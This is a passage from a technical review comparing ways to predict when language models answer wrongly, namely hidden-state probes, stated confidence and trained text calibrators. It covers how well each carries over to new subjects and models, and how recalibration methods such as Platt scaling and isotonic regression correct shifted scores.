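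Routing is an exception. When a deployer chooses between two models for each question, the choice affects accuracy only if one model would be right and the other wrong. On factual questions of this kind, self-probes have a small but real advantage.

### Hidden states against the visible text

Once a model has started to reason, an outsider can read what it has written. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests whether the model's hidden states provide information that this text doesn't. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, and the study included only responses that had not stated an answer by that point.

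The probe's AUROC was 0.758, far above the 0.515 from the model's token probabilities. Among classifiers that read the same 48 tokens as text, one based on word frequencies reached 0.641, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B reached 0.552, and a fine-tuned DeBERTa reached 0.770, about the same as the probe. Testing only the first two would have suggested that the hidden states held information missing from the text.

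DeBERTa's result is fragile because the test included only 45 wrong answers. Grading each response by its first final answer instead of its last lowered DeBERTa's score to 0.523, while the probe's stayed at 0.777. A second set of 1,164 puzzles gives better evidence that text is enough to predict correctness. Given a right and a wrong response to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, DeBERTa 72% and the word-frequency classifier 75%.

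Results on the second set also depend heavily on the baseline. A predictor using token probabilities and simple facts about the puzzle, such as the number of steps in its proof, had an AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.683 for one using the hidden states. Using both gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the increase ran from −0.006 to 0.109. On school mathematics problems, the probe did no better than chance when it had to distinguish correct from incorrect responses to the same problem, though that test was too small to rule out a modest effect.

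### What an outsider gives up

Most of these comparisons use small models and hidden states from the end of the question. That position may explain why Ashuach and colleagues found no advantage in mathematics. Success on a long problem depends partly on steps the model hasn't taken yet, so its hidden states at that point may contain little private information. Probes such as Xi and colleagues' do much better when applied after the reasoning, but that study's strongest baseline wasn't another model reading the same reasoning.

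A better test would give the question, the reasoning and the answer to both the target model and an equally capable model, and train the same kind of probe on each. Researchers could run this test on open models now. For the strongest closed models, only the provider can build the self-probe, so outsiders can't check whether privileged knowledge grows with capability. The results for Qwen3-32B don't suggest that it grows. On disputed questions, the model's self-probe had a layer-averaged advantage of 0.022 on TriviaQA, 0.015 on HotpotQA and none on Mintaka. These advantages were no larger than those of the smaller models.

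On current evidence, a deployer who predicts a model's errors from the question alone loses at most about 0.03 AUROC by using another model of similar ability instead of the model itself. When the calibrator also reads the answer, the other model's ability matters more. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, replacing Llama with the stronger Qwen as the calibrator for Llama's answers raised AUROC by 0.087, and replacing Qwen with the weaker Llama for Qwen's answers lowered it by 0.054.

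Someone deploying a frontier model may have no equally strong outside model to predict its errors, but training a weaker one on more graded answers can partly compensate. The Generalized Correctness Model, which is much smaller than Llama3-70B, predicted Llama3-70B's errors with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.788 for Llama3-70B trained on its own graded answers.

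## Does a calibrator carry over to new subjects better than stated confidence?

Training a calibrator on more graded answers improves it on the subjects those answers cover, but a product's users will also ask about other subjects. On a new subject, the calibrator may stop ranking right answers above wrong ones, which lowers AUROC. It may also still rank them well but give probabilities that are too high or too low, which raises ECE.

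Suppose a calibrator scores half of all answers 0.9 and the other half 0.6, and on its training subject 90% and 60% of those answers are correct. On a harder subject it still gives each score to half the answers, but only 60% and 20% are correct. AUROC hardly changes, from 0.70 to 0.71, while ECE rises from 0 to 0.35. If a deployer delivers only answers that score at least 0.8, the share of delivered answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%.

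Stated confidence usually hasn't been fitted to graded answers from one subject. It can still get worse on a new subject if the model keeps stating 90% while its accuracy falls. A fair test therefore scores the calibrator and stated confidence on the same sets of questions and compares how much each one's error changes between sets. The size of the error matters too, because a signal that is equally bad on every set is stable but not useful.

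### From trivia to other facts

Xi and colleagues tested this with their probe, which reads a reasoning model's hidden state just before the model writes its answer. They trained the probe on Qwen3-14B's trivia responses, also used trivia to choose its layer and other settings, and then applied it unchanged to three other sets of factual questions. EntityQuestions asks for single facts about people, places and works, many of them obscure. NQ-open contains queries that people typed into a search engine, and SimpleQA contains short questions chosen because they are hard.

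Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did the same for six open models with their probe at the end of the question. They trained it on trivia and tested it on the birth years of notable people, the countries of cities, Olympic gold medals, simple arithmetic, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Their probe doesn't output probabilities, so only its ranking can be compared.

The table compares the two studies. Its figures for the six open models are averages, and its stated-confidence AUROC for SimpleQA is inferred from the average that Xi and colleagues report.

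| Target model | Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Trivia | Trivia | 0.948 | 0.825 | 0.015 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3-14B | Trivia | EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.812 | 0.014 | 0.529 |
| Qwen3-14B | Trivia | NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.705 | 0.078 | 0.436 |
| Qwen3-14B | Trivia | SimpleQA | 0.704 | 0.63 | 0.075 | 0.661 |
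| Qwen3-14B | Trivia | MATH-500 | 0.864 | 0.638 | 0.398 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3-14B | MMLU | MMLU | 0.857 | 0.729 | 0.030 | 0.085 |
| Qwen3-14B | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | 0.828 | 0.697 | 0.089 | 0.127 |
| Six open models | Trivia | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.57 | – | – |
| Six open models | Trivia | Birth years | 0.75 | 0.58 | – | – |
| Six open models | Trivia | Cities | 0.84 | 0.63 | – | – |
| Six open models | Trivia | Medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | – | – |
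| Six open models | Trivia | Arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 | – | – |
| Six open models | Trivia | GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.54 | – | – |

On the factual sets, the two signals differ most in how well calibrated they remain. Qwen3-14B got 73% of the trivia questions right but only 27% of EntityQuestions. The ECE of its stated confidence rose by 0.351 between the two, while the probe's did not rise. Accuracy was 44% on NQ-open and 7% on SimpleQA. Compared with trivia, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.258 higher on NQ-open and 0.483 higher on SimpleQA, while the probe's was about 0.06 higher on each.

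The model stated lower confidence on the harder sets, but not nearly low enough to match its accuracy. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, or roughly 91% on trivia, 80% on EntityQuestions, 88% on NQ-open and 73% on SimpleQA. Giving every answer a score of 0.73, the model's accuracy on trivia, would have produced ECEs of 0.46 on EntityQuestions, 0.29 on NQ-open and 0.66 on SimpleQA. Stated confidence did no better than this constant score on SimpleQA and did worse on the other two.

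Both signals ranked answers less well on the new question sets than on trivia, and by similar amounts. The probe's AUROC fell by 0.035 on EntityQuestions, 0.122 on NQ-open and 0.244 on SimpleQA, while that of stated confidence fell by 0.013, 0.120 and about 0.20. The probe still ranked answers better on every set because its AUROC was already higher on trivia. On Ministral 3 8B, the other model that Xi and colleagues tested, the probe's lead shrank from 0.25 on trivia to 0.10 on SimpleQA.

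The probe also produced a score for every response, while Qwen3-14B sometimes failed to state a readable confidence figure. It gave one in 98% of its trivia responses, but in only 90% on EntityQuestions, 85% on SimpleQA and 72% on NQ-open.

### Giving stated confidence the same grades

The probe had a clear advantage in this comparison because it was trained on about 10,000 graded answers, while stated confidence used none. To correct for this, Xi and colleagues fitted a map from stated confidence to observed accuracy on trivia. On new trivia questions, the mapped confidence had an ECE of 0.013, slightly better than the probe's. On the other three sets, the mapped confidence had an average ECE of 0.274, compared with 0.056 for the probe.

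They also trained a classifier on features an outsider can see or compute: response length, stated confidence, the number of hesitations and token probabilities. Its ECE was 0.042 on trivia and 0.332 on average elsewhere. So training on trivia grades alone is not enough to produce a signal that stays reliable on other facts, and the information the probe gets from the hidden state seems to matter.

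A more thorough approach is to train the model itself to state its confidence, so that stated confidence is also learned on a particular subject. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained a language model to state its observed accuracy as its confidence. Xi and colleagues used a similar target as a comparison, training Qwen3-14B to state its accuracy over repeated attempts at each trivia question. This lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.178 to 0.093 on trivia, and from 0.542 to 0.227 on average over the other three sets. Training on trivia therefore helped on other facts too, but the remaining error was about four times the probe's.

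The probe's result also doesn't depend on a lucky choice of layer. Forty configurations of the Qwen3-14B probe were almost tied on trivia, and Xi and colleagues report the worst ECE among them on each new set: 0.079 on EntityQuestions, 0.164 on NQ-open and 0.132 on SimpleQA. A deployer with only trivia grades could have picked any of them and still had much better calibrated probabilities than the model stated. Performance on new sets declined in layers near the output, so those layers are best avoided.

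The SimpleQA figures make the probe look more useful than it was. Only 7% of the answers were right, so giving every answer a score of 0 would have produced an ECE and a Brier score of 0.066, slightly better than the probe's 0.075 and 0.076. Unlike stated confidence, the probe correctly gave low scores to most of the set, but its probabilities would have helped little in finding the few correct answers.

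### Why the probe's probabilities held up

If a calibrator's average score for right answers and its average score for wrong answers both stay the same across subjects, it can't stay calibrated on a harder one. The probe's trivia results show how large the calibration error would have been.

If the probe's scores on trivia were calibrated, they averaged 0.30 for wrong answers and 0.89 for right ones. Both averages follow from the probe's Brier score of 0.081 and the 27.1% of answers that were wrong. An answer with a calibrated score *p* is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so wrong answers contribute the average of *p*(1 − *p*) to the overall average score. For calibrated scores, that contribution equals the Brier score, so dividing it by the share of wrong answers gives their average score, 0.081/0.271 = 0.30. The average for right answers is found in the same way.

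If those two averages had stayed fixed on EntityQuestions, the probe's average score would have been:

0.27 × 0.89 + 0.73 × 0.30 = 0.46

That is 0.19 above the model's accuracy, but the ECE was only 0.014. On SimpleQA, the same calculation predicts an error of at least 0.27, but the ECE was 0.075. The probe must have given answers on the new sets lower scores than trivia answers with the same correctness.

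A likely reason is that the hidden state reflects how familiar the subject of a question is to the model. Cheang and colleagues found that most wrong answers about obscure people and places have hidden states unlike those of successful recall. So when a question set has many obscure subjects, the calibrator's scores fall by about as much as accuracy does. This also fits Xi and colleagues' weak results when comparing answers to the same question, since the subject is equally familiar for every answer.

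The explanation should apply to questions that a model answers from memory, but there is no obvious reason for it to apply when a model fails because it made a mistake partway through a calculation.

### Single subjects and multiple choice

The tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues are useful because each new question set covers one narrow subject, so a probe can't raise its AUROC by scoring answers in an easier subject, such as history, above answers in a harder one, such as law. On the sets about birth years, cities and medals, the probe trained on trivia separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did for all six models.

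It also beat an assessor trained on embeddings of the same trivia questions in 17 of these 18 cases, all except Qwen 2.5 7B on medals. The assessor had been slightly better on trivia, with an average AUROC of 0.81 against 0.78. On the new sets, its AUROC fell to 0.66 for birth years, 0.68 for cities and 0.61 for medals. An assessor can learn from graded trivia that a model is weak on opera or strong on football, but that helps little when every question asks which country a city is in.

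Stated confidence was a weak baseline. For Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was between 0.499 and 0.502 on trivia and all three factual sets, so it was no better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Stated confidence did better for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, scoring 0.594 on birth years, 0.694 on cities and 0.665 on medals, but the probe scored 0.708, 0.880 and 0.770 on the same answers.

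How well a probe carried over also depended on its training set. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate probe on each set and tested it on all the others. The directions learned from the narrow sets were mostly at right angles to one another, except those for cities and birth years, so a probe trained on medals had mostly learned something specific to medals. The trivia probe carried over best, probably because its training questions were varied.

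The advantage in calibration was smaller on multiple-choice questions. Xi and colleagues trained another probe on four-option knowledge questions from MMLU and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. The probe's ECE rose from 0.030 to 0.089, and the ECE of stated confidence rose from 0.085 to 0.127. AUROC fell by about 0.03 for both. The probe was better on both exams, but its ECE rose by more. One possible cause is that it had learned from questions where a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and on MMLU-Pro that chance falls to a tenth.

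### From facts to mathematics

On math, which is further from the trivia questions used in training, the two studies' results seem to conflict. The trivia-trained probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had an average AUROC of 0.56 on GSM8K, hardly better than chance, and training on more trivia questions did not help. The trivia-trained probe of Xi and colleagues reached 0.864 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems harder than those in GSM8K, while stated confidence reached only 0.638.

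But the probe's scores were poorly calibrated on MATH-500. Qwen3-14B got 94% of the answers right, and the probe's ECE was 0.398, so its average score was only about 0.55 if it scored too low throughout. The change in accuracy from trivia explains little of this gap. If the probe had kept its trivia averages of 0.89 for right answers and 0.30 for wrong ones, its average score on MATH-500 would have been 0.86, less than 0.1 below accuracy.

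The rest of the error may come from a shift in the hidden states between subjects. The probe computes sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*), where training on trivia has fixed *w* and *b*, so only the hidden state *h* changes. Suppose hidden states in mathematics differ from those in trivia by the same vector *d*, whether the answer is right or wrong. The value inside the sigmoid then changes by *w* · *d* for every answer. If *w* · *d* is −2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.72 and 0.70 becomes 0.24. The answers stay in the same order, but all the probabilities are too low.

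A shift of this kind would leave AUROC unchanged, so it can't explain the failure on GSM8K. The direction *w* did not separate right answers from wrong ones on that dataset.

One possible explanation is where each probe reads the hidden state. Just before a reasoning model answers, its hidden state may reflect whether its reasoning reached a settled conclusion, and that could look similar in trivia and in mathematics. At the end of the question, the model has not yet done any reasoning.

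However, the question's last token holds useful information about mathematics. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report that probes trained on each of their datasets, including GSM8K, did at least reasonably well on new questions from the same dataset. The trivia probe therefore missed information that was available. It did rank simple arithmetic well, with an average AUROC of 0.83. The trivia-trained head of Kadavath and colleagues, which also reads the end of the question, likewise ranked arithmetic far better than word problems. A sum's difficulty is clear from the size of its numbers, but a word problem's difficulty can lie in steps that the question doesn't spell out.

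The two studies also used different classifiers and target models. The models in the GSM8K test got between 11% and 44% of the problems right, which is low enough to suggest that they answered without working through the steps, whereas Qwen3-14B reasoned at length and was nearly always right.

There is also reason for some caution about the 0.864. Xi and colleagues could compare the signals only on the 70% of responses with a readable stated confidence. About 200 of those responses were wrong, and because each problem had ten attempts, they probably came from far fewer than 200 problems. The comparison also has no baseline for response length, even though reasoning models tend to write more on problems they fail. To find out how much the reading position matters, someone would have to train probes on one model's trivia answers at both positions and test them on the same mathematics responses.

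Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.045 on MATH-500, the best calibration in the comparison. It looked well calibrated because the model stated about 99% confidence on average and was right 94% of the time. Its Brier score of 0.052 is almost exactly what a constant score of 0.944 would get. The same habit of stating very high confidence made these scores useless on SimpleQA.

### Text calibrators on new subjects

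Text calibrators show the same difference between ranking and scale. Xiao and colleagues trained their Generalized Correctness Model on MMLU responses and tested it on trivia. It kept its AUROC, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for a version trained on trivia. The chance of a lucky guess had changed along with the subject, because only the MMLU questions were multiple choice.

Pinocchio appears to do better. Hayes and colleagues found that it lost only 0.002 AUROC on benchmarks it wasn't trained on. Two features of the experiment may have kept the loss small.

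Varied training data may help a calibrator carry over to new subjects. Hayes and colleagues worked with twenty benchmarks, so a benchmark left out of training may still have resembled some that were included. The head that Kadavath and colleagues trained did better on unfamiliar word problems after training on four tasks instead of one. A deployer who trains a calibrator on one product's questions shouldn't expect Pinocchio's result.

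The other factor is pooled scoring, which compares right and wrong answers between benchmarks as well as within them. If ten benchmarks have equal size and equal accuracy, only one right–wrong pair in ten comes from a single benchmark, so AUROC within benchmarks could fall by 0.02 while the pooled figure fell by 0.002. Pooling can therefore hide a modest loss within benchmarks. It could not hide a collapse unless results on the comparisons between benchmarks improved at the same time, so the variety of the training data is probably the more important factor.

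The 0.002 also measures only ranking. Pinocchio's ECE was already 0.107 on benchmarks it had trained on, and a stable AUROC doesn't guarantee that its probabilities will be as well calibrated on others.

### Findings against probes

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, which compared probes with stated confidence on models that don't reason before answering. According to Xi and colleagues, Kapoor and Gruver's team found that probes on an unchanged model generalize poorly, and trained a separate correctness model instead.

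*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers that detect statements unsupported by a text in the prompt. On RAGTruth, a dataset with three kinds of task, logistic regression on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B had an AUROC of 0.795. When trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about passages, it scored 0.514. Four other detectors scored between 0.485 and 0.552.

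These detectors had learned little that could carry over to new subjects. In one RAGTruth task, the model turns structured data into prose. Llama 2 7B made unsupported statements in 86% of its responses to that task, compared with about half in the other two tasks. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every response to the data task and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.712, similar to the published detectors' 0.704 to 0.746. The data task's prompts are in JSON, a format for structured data, and a probe could identify them perfectly from the hidden states.

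A detector that has learned to recognize JSON will fail on SQuAD. For the transfer test, Dubanowska and colleagues mostly used the layers and settings that had done best on the three tasks together, which favours detectors that rely on this shortcut. The result is therefore strong evidence that detectors transfer poorly when one task has most of the errors in the training data. It is weaker evidence about probes trained on varied questions of one type, and it concerns faithfulness to a text rather than factual correctness. The experiment did not include stated confidence.

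Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared probes with the model's average token probability instead of its stated confidence. They used 500 trivia questions and seven models. Token probability ranked answers better for all five models with 410 million parameters or more. For Qwen2.5 7B its AUROC was 0.752 against the probe's 0.671, and for Pythia 6.9B, 0.761 against 0.660. (The abstract gives a larger gap for Pythia 6.9B, 0.157.)

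Roy and colleagues took their training and test questions from the same trivia set, so their result does not test transfer, but it does show that a probe can be outperformed even on the subject it was trained on. Each probe had only about 400 training answers, whereas Xi and colleagues used 10,000. Six of the seven models also had no instruction training, and such training can make token probabilities less reliable. On Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.636 on trivia and 0.586 on average over the other three factual sets, with ECEs of 0.251 and 0.695. A deployer should not expect Roy and colleagues' result to hold for a current model.

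Yang and colleagues present the most serious challenge, because they tested stated confidence itself and used a more capable model. They asked three models how likely they were to answer a question correctly and let them reason before giving a number. They compared these estimates with those of a probe that reads the last token of the question, and measured both against the share of correct answers in 100 attempts. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence had the better Brier score on five of seven datasets.

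| Dataset | Brier, stated | Brier, probe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.120 | 0.103 |
| SimpleQA | 0.189 | 0.026 |
| GSM8K | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| MATH-500 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| AIME | 0.058 | 0.097 |
| MMLU | 0.080 | 0.088 |
| GPQA | 0.107 | 0.146 |

Stated confidence was better than the probes on the mathematics and exam questions and worse on the two sets that test memory for facts. That makes sense if gpt-oss-20b worked on the problem in its reasoning before it gave a number, since the probe was applied at the end of the question, before any reasoning, and reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. Each probe had trained on other questions from the same source, so a probe trained on another subject would probably have done worse.

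The result depends on the model as much as on the subject. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the probe had the better Brier score on all seven datasets for Olmo 3 7B and for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is an unusual subject for a calibrator because nobody knows the right answer when the model answers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict world events from news articles. They trained probes that combine hidden states from all of the model's reasoning, and report that the probes had a much lower ECE than the model's stated probabilities. They found the same for two general models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

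Sarfati and colleagues trained the GLM probes on 11,835 forecasts and tested them on 2,960 others from the same collection of questions. The result extends the evidence for probes to forecasting, but only for probes trained on that task. To keep the answer hidden from the probes, they cut each response before its final answer. They also excluded responses whose reasoning had already revealed the answer, which left only 423 GLM-4.7-Flash responses with a usable stated confidence.

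### Choosing a signal for a new subject

None of these probe tests includes a closed frontier model. The little evidence about the strongest models concerns stated confidence, and it suggests that how well confidence matches accuracy still depends heavily on the subject. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence almost matched its accuracy on Sánchez's chart-reading quiz, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was far too confident about settling Khaitan and colleagues' open conjectures. The quiz was small and the tasks have almost nothing in common, but a deployer who had checked stated confidence only on charts would have trusted it far too much on conjectures.

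For an open model and short factual questions, a probe trained on varied trivia is a better choice than stated confidence because it ranks answers better and its probabilities shift with the difficulty of the question set. For problems that the model solves by reasoning, stated confidence can be the better forecast, as it was for gpt-oss-20b, so a deployer has more reason to try it first. A probe that reads the end of the question is a poor choice for these problems unless it was trained on similar ones.

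The choice also depends on how the deployer uses the score. The MATH-500 probe gave an average score of about 0.55, although 94% of the answers were right. It would not suit a deployer who delivers only answers scoring above 0.9, because at least four in ten would go to review. A deployer who can review one answer in ten can instead select the lowest-scoring tenth. Only the ranking matters for this use, and the probe ranked answers much better than stated confidence did.

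## How is a calibrator adapted to a new subject or a new model?

Anyone who moves a calibrator to a new subject or a new target model should first grade a sample of answers from the new setting. The sample's AUROC shows how well the calibrator still ranks right answers above wrong ones, and the gap between the average score and the share of right answers shows whether the probabilities have shifted. Hayes and colleagues recommend recalibrating Pinocchio if only the probabilities have shifted, and retraining it if the ranking has also got worse.

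A hundred graded answers give only a rough estimate of a calibrator's AUROC. If half of the answers are right and the true AUROC is 0.80, the measured value will usually fall between 0.71 and 0.89. That is enough to tell a working calibrator from a useless one, but not to detect a drop from 0.80 to 0.75. If only ten of the answers are wrong, the range widens to roughly 0.68 to 0.92.

ECE is unreliable with so few answers. Fifteen bins would hold about seven answers each, and even perfectly calibrated scores, spread evenly from 0 to 1, would have an ECE of about 0.12 by chance. Comparing the average score with the share of right answers is more reliable. For the same calibrated scores, the two will usually be within 0.08 of each other, so a larger gap suggests a real shift.

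### Correcting a shifted scale

Platt scaling corrects a shift by fitting a curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

*p*(new) = sigmoid(*a* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *b*)

The logarithm turns the old score *p* into log odds. Changing *b* moves every score up or down, and changing *a* spreads the scores out or pulls them together. For example, if a change of subject lowers the log odds of every answer by 2, setting *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 restores the old scores. If *a* is positive, the order of the answers and the AUROC stay the same.

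Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. It sorts the graded answers by score and starts with each answer's grade, 0 or 1, as its probability. Wherever an answer has a higher probability than the next one, it replaces both with their average, repeating this until no such pair remains. For six answers sorted by rising score with grades 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the result is 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1.

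This staircase can correct distortions that Platt scaling can't, but it can also overfit when there are few grades. In the example, the two highest-scoring answers get a probability of 1 based on two grades. The steps also create ties, which can change AUROC. Hayes and colleagues tried both methods on three of the models in Pinocchio's training data, with 100 graded answers from each. Average ECE fell from 0.096 to about 0.064 with either method. AUROC stayed at 0.874 with Platt scaling and fell to 0.866 with isotonic regression.

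They then tried four open models whose answers Pinocchio had not been trained on. For each model, they fitted the maps on 100 graded answers, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 25 random splits.

| Target model | AUROC | ECE, original | ECE, Platt | ECE, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.828 | 0.213 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.801 | 0.282 | 0.078 | 0.055 |
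| OLMo 2 7B | 0.825 | 0.296 | 0.066 | 0.052 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 0.793 | 0.251 | 0.081 | 0.062 |

Most of the original error was probably a general overestimate, which is easy to correct. Pinocchio's training answers came from much stronger models, and weaker models get fewer of these hard questions right.

Xiao and colleagues corrected their Generalized Correctness Model in the same way after moving it from MMLU to trivia. They fit a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, to 5% of the trivia dataset, or roughly 700 graded answers. ECE fell from 0.105 to 0.031, close to that of a calibrator trained on trivia. The share of correct yes-or-no predictions rose from 82.8% to 84.4%, matching that calibrator.

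Recalibration can also make calibration worse. When Xiao and colleagues applied it to trivia calibrators that were already well calibrated, Platt scaling raised average ECE by 0.013 and isotonic regression raised it by 0.005, while the spline lowered it by 0.002. They note that Platt scaling can compress the scores and so remove confident predictions. This happens if the software puts the probability into the sigmoid instead of its log odds, because no choice of *a* and *b* then leaves good scores unchanged. For example, sigmoid(5*p* − 2.5) turns 0.99 into 0.92. A deployer should therefore recalibrate only after finding a shift, and should test the new map on graded answers not used to fit it.

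### Correcting for a changed base rate

If the only change is how often the target model is right, the deployer can correct the scores with Bayes' rule and needs to estimate just one number, the new accuracy. The base rate is the share of answers that are right. With an old base rate *π* and a new one *π′*, the correction is:

odds(new) = odds(old) × [*π′*/(1 − *π′*)] / [*π*/(1 − *π*)]

Suppose a calibrator gives an answer a score of 0.80 in a setting where 70% of answers are right. The score corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, and the base rate to odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Dividing 4 by 2.33 gives 1.71, so right answers get this score 1.71 times as often as wrong ones. In a new setting where 30% of answers are right, the base rate corresponds to odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.71 gives odds of 0.73, which is a probability of 0.42.

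The correction matters most to a deployer with a fixed threshold. In this example, an answer needs an old score of 0.98 to have a 90% chance of being right in the new setting. An imprecise estimate of the new accuracy also makes the corrected probability imprecise. If 30 of 100 graded answers are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 39%, so the corrected probability could be between 0.31 and 0.52.

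The calculation assumes that the old scores were calibrated and that the distributions of scores among right answers and among wrong answers are each the same in both settings. The second assumption is plausible if the new setting has the same kinds of answers in different proportions. It fails if the calibrator already lowers its scores on harder questions, as Xi and colleagues' probe did when they moved it from trivia to EntityQuestions. Accuracy fell from 73% to 27% there, and correcting for that fall would have counted the difficulty twice, changing an accurate score of 0.80 to 0.35.

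The same assumption would let a deployer estimate accuracy in a new setting without grading any answers. On trivia, this probe's scores averaged 0.89 for right answers and 0.30 for wrong ones. If those averages held in the new setting, an overall average of 0.50 would mean that about 34% of answers were right. But on EntityQuestions the probe's scores averaged about 0.27, below the trivia average for wrong answers, so the estimated accuracy would be negative. A deployer can check the assumption by grading a sample and comparing the average scores of right and wrong answers with those from the old setting.

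### When the ranking is lost

None of these corrections can separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score. Hayes and colleagues trained several versions of Pinocchio, each without one group of related benchmarks, and tested each version on the group left out of its training. Recalibrating with about 100 labels cut ECE from 0.271 to 0.050 with Platt scaling and to 0.080 with isotonic regression, but did not restore the calibrator's lost performance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

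Restoring the ranking takes new information, which usually means training on graded answers from the new setting. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) did this for a model that finds answers to questions in a passage of text. Without using the model's internals, they trained a random forest on 500 graded answers from each new set of questions. The forest's inputs included estimates of how much each type of word, such as the proper nouns in the question, influenced the model's answer. They made these estimates by hiding many combinations of words and recording how the model's prediction changed, which takes a lot of compute because each answer requires many runs.

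Their measure averages the quality of the answers the system gives, on a scale from 0 to 100, as it goes from answering only its highest-scoring questions to answering all of them. The table compares the calibrator with the model's own probability. In the adversarial set, each passage ends with a misleading sentence.

| Question set | Model's own probability | 100 labels | 300 labels | 500 labels |
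|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial passages | 70.9 | 78.7 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.2 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 78.2 |

A simpler calibrator that used answer probabilities and text lengths did worse than the model's own probability on TriviaQA and HotpotQA when trained on only 100 labels. A hundred labels may be enough to fit the two parameters in Platt scaling, but too few to train a classifier from scratch.

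A calibrator trained on another subject sometimes helped without any new labels, but a badly matched one can be worse than none. The calibrator trained on HotpotQA scored 77.9 on TriviaQA, and the one trained on TriviaQA scored 77.0 on HotpotQA, both better than the model's own probability. The calibrator trained on adversarial passages scored 71.4 on HotpotQA, more than four points worse than the model's own probability.

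Retraining can help a lot when the new task is very different. Hayes and colleagues used Pinocchio to judge whether generated images matched their prompts, and its AUROC was 0.736 before retraining. After training on graded images from four image generators, its average AUROC on a fifth was 0.953. Each retrained version used about 3,000 of the 3,750 graded images for training.

A deployer who expects the subject to change again can train the calibrator on several subjects from the start. Xiao and colleagues trained one calibrator on MMLU and trivia together and compared it with calibrators trained on each alone. For the two target models they report, AUROC rose by 0.005 to 0.011, but for Llama 3.1 8B's trivia answers ECE also rose, from 0.029 to 0.046. Each subject may therefore still need its own recalibration. Xiao and colleagues did not test the combined calibrator on a third subject.

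The form of the training answers matters as well as their subject. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. On long responses, probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC than probes trained on long responses, and adding more short answers did not close the gap. Probes trained on long responses lost less than 0.05 when tested on short answers. A deployer whose product writes long reports should therefore grade some long reports for training, even though short answers take less work to grade.

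### Changing the target model

A probe is harder to adapt to a new target model than a text calibrator is, because its weights are fitted to the hidden states of one layer of one model. Another model's hidden states may have a different length, and even if they don't, the numbers mean something different. The deployer can reuse the questions and the answer key, but has to run the new model, grade its answers and fit a new probe. An update to the same model may also change its hidden states enough to require refitting the probe.

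A text calibrator can score a new model's answers without retraining. Hayes and colleagues tested Pinocchio on thirteen models from eight organizations, none of them in its training data, and left the model's name out of the prompt. Average AUROC was 0.814, compared with 0.862 on new answers from models in the training data. Across the thirteen models, AUROC ranged from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after Pinocchio was trained, AUROC was 0.804, with an uncertainty of about 0.05 either way because there were only 380 responses.

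These results are stronger evidence for transfer to a new model than for transfer to a new model and a new subject at once. The new models appear to have answered questions from the same benchmarks that Pinocchio trained on, so Pinocchio could still use what it had learned about which benchmarks are hard. Performance will probably drop more when the subject and the model both change.

Including weaker models in the training data greatly improved the calibrator's performance on unseen models. When Hayes and colleagues trained only on the four strongest models, average AUROC on eleven unseen models was 0.649. Adding GPT-5-mini raised it to 0.778, and adding GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 raised it to 0.814. GPT-5-mini's answers increased the amount of training data by less than a quarter, so their variety probably mattered more than their number. Many of the unseen models were small or old, and a calibrator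 trained only on the strongest models can learn little about the mistakes weaker ones make.

In an earlier experiment with three models, calibrators also did better on a new model when they were trained on answers from more than one model. Calibrators trained on one model's answers had an average AUROC of 0.712 on the other two models. Training on two models' answers and testing on the third gave 0.843. The number of training answers changed along with the number of source models, so we can't tell which caused the gain.

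Xiao and colleagues got even better results on MMLU, where they tested their calibrator on two models it hadn't been trained on. The table compares it with calibrators trained on about 10,000 graded answers from the target model.

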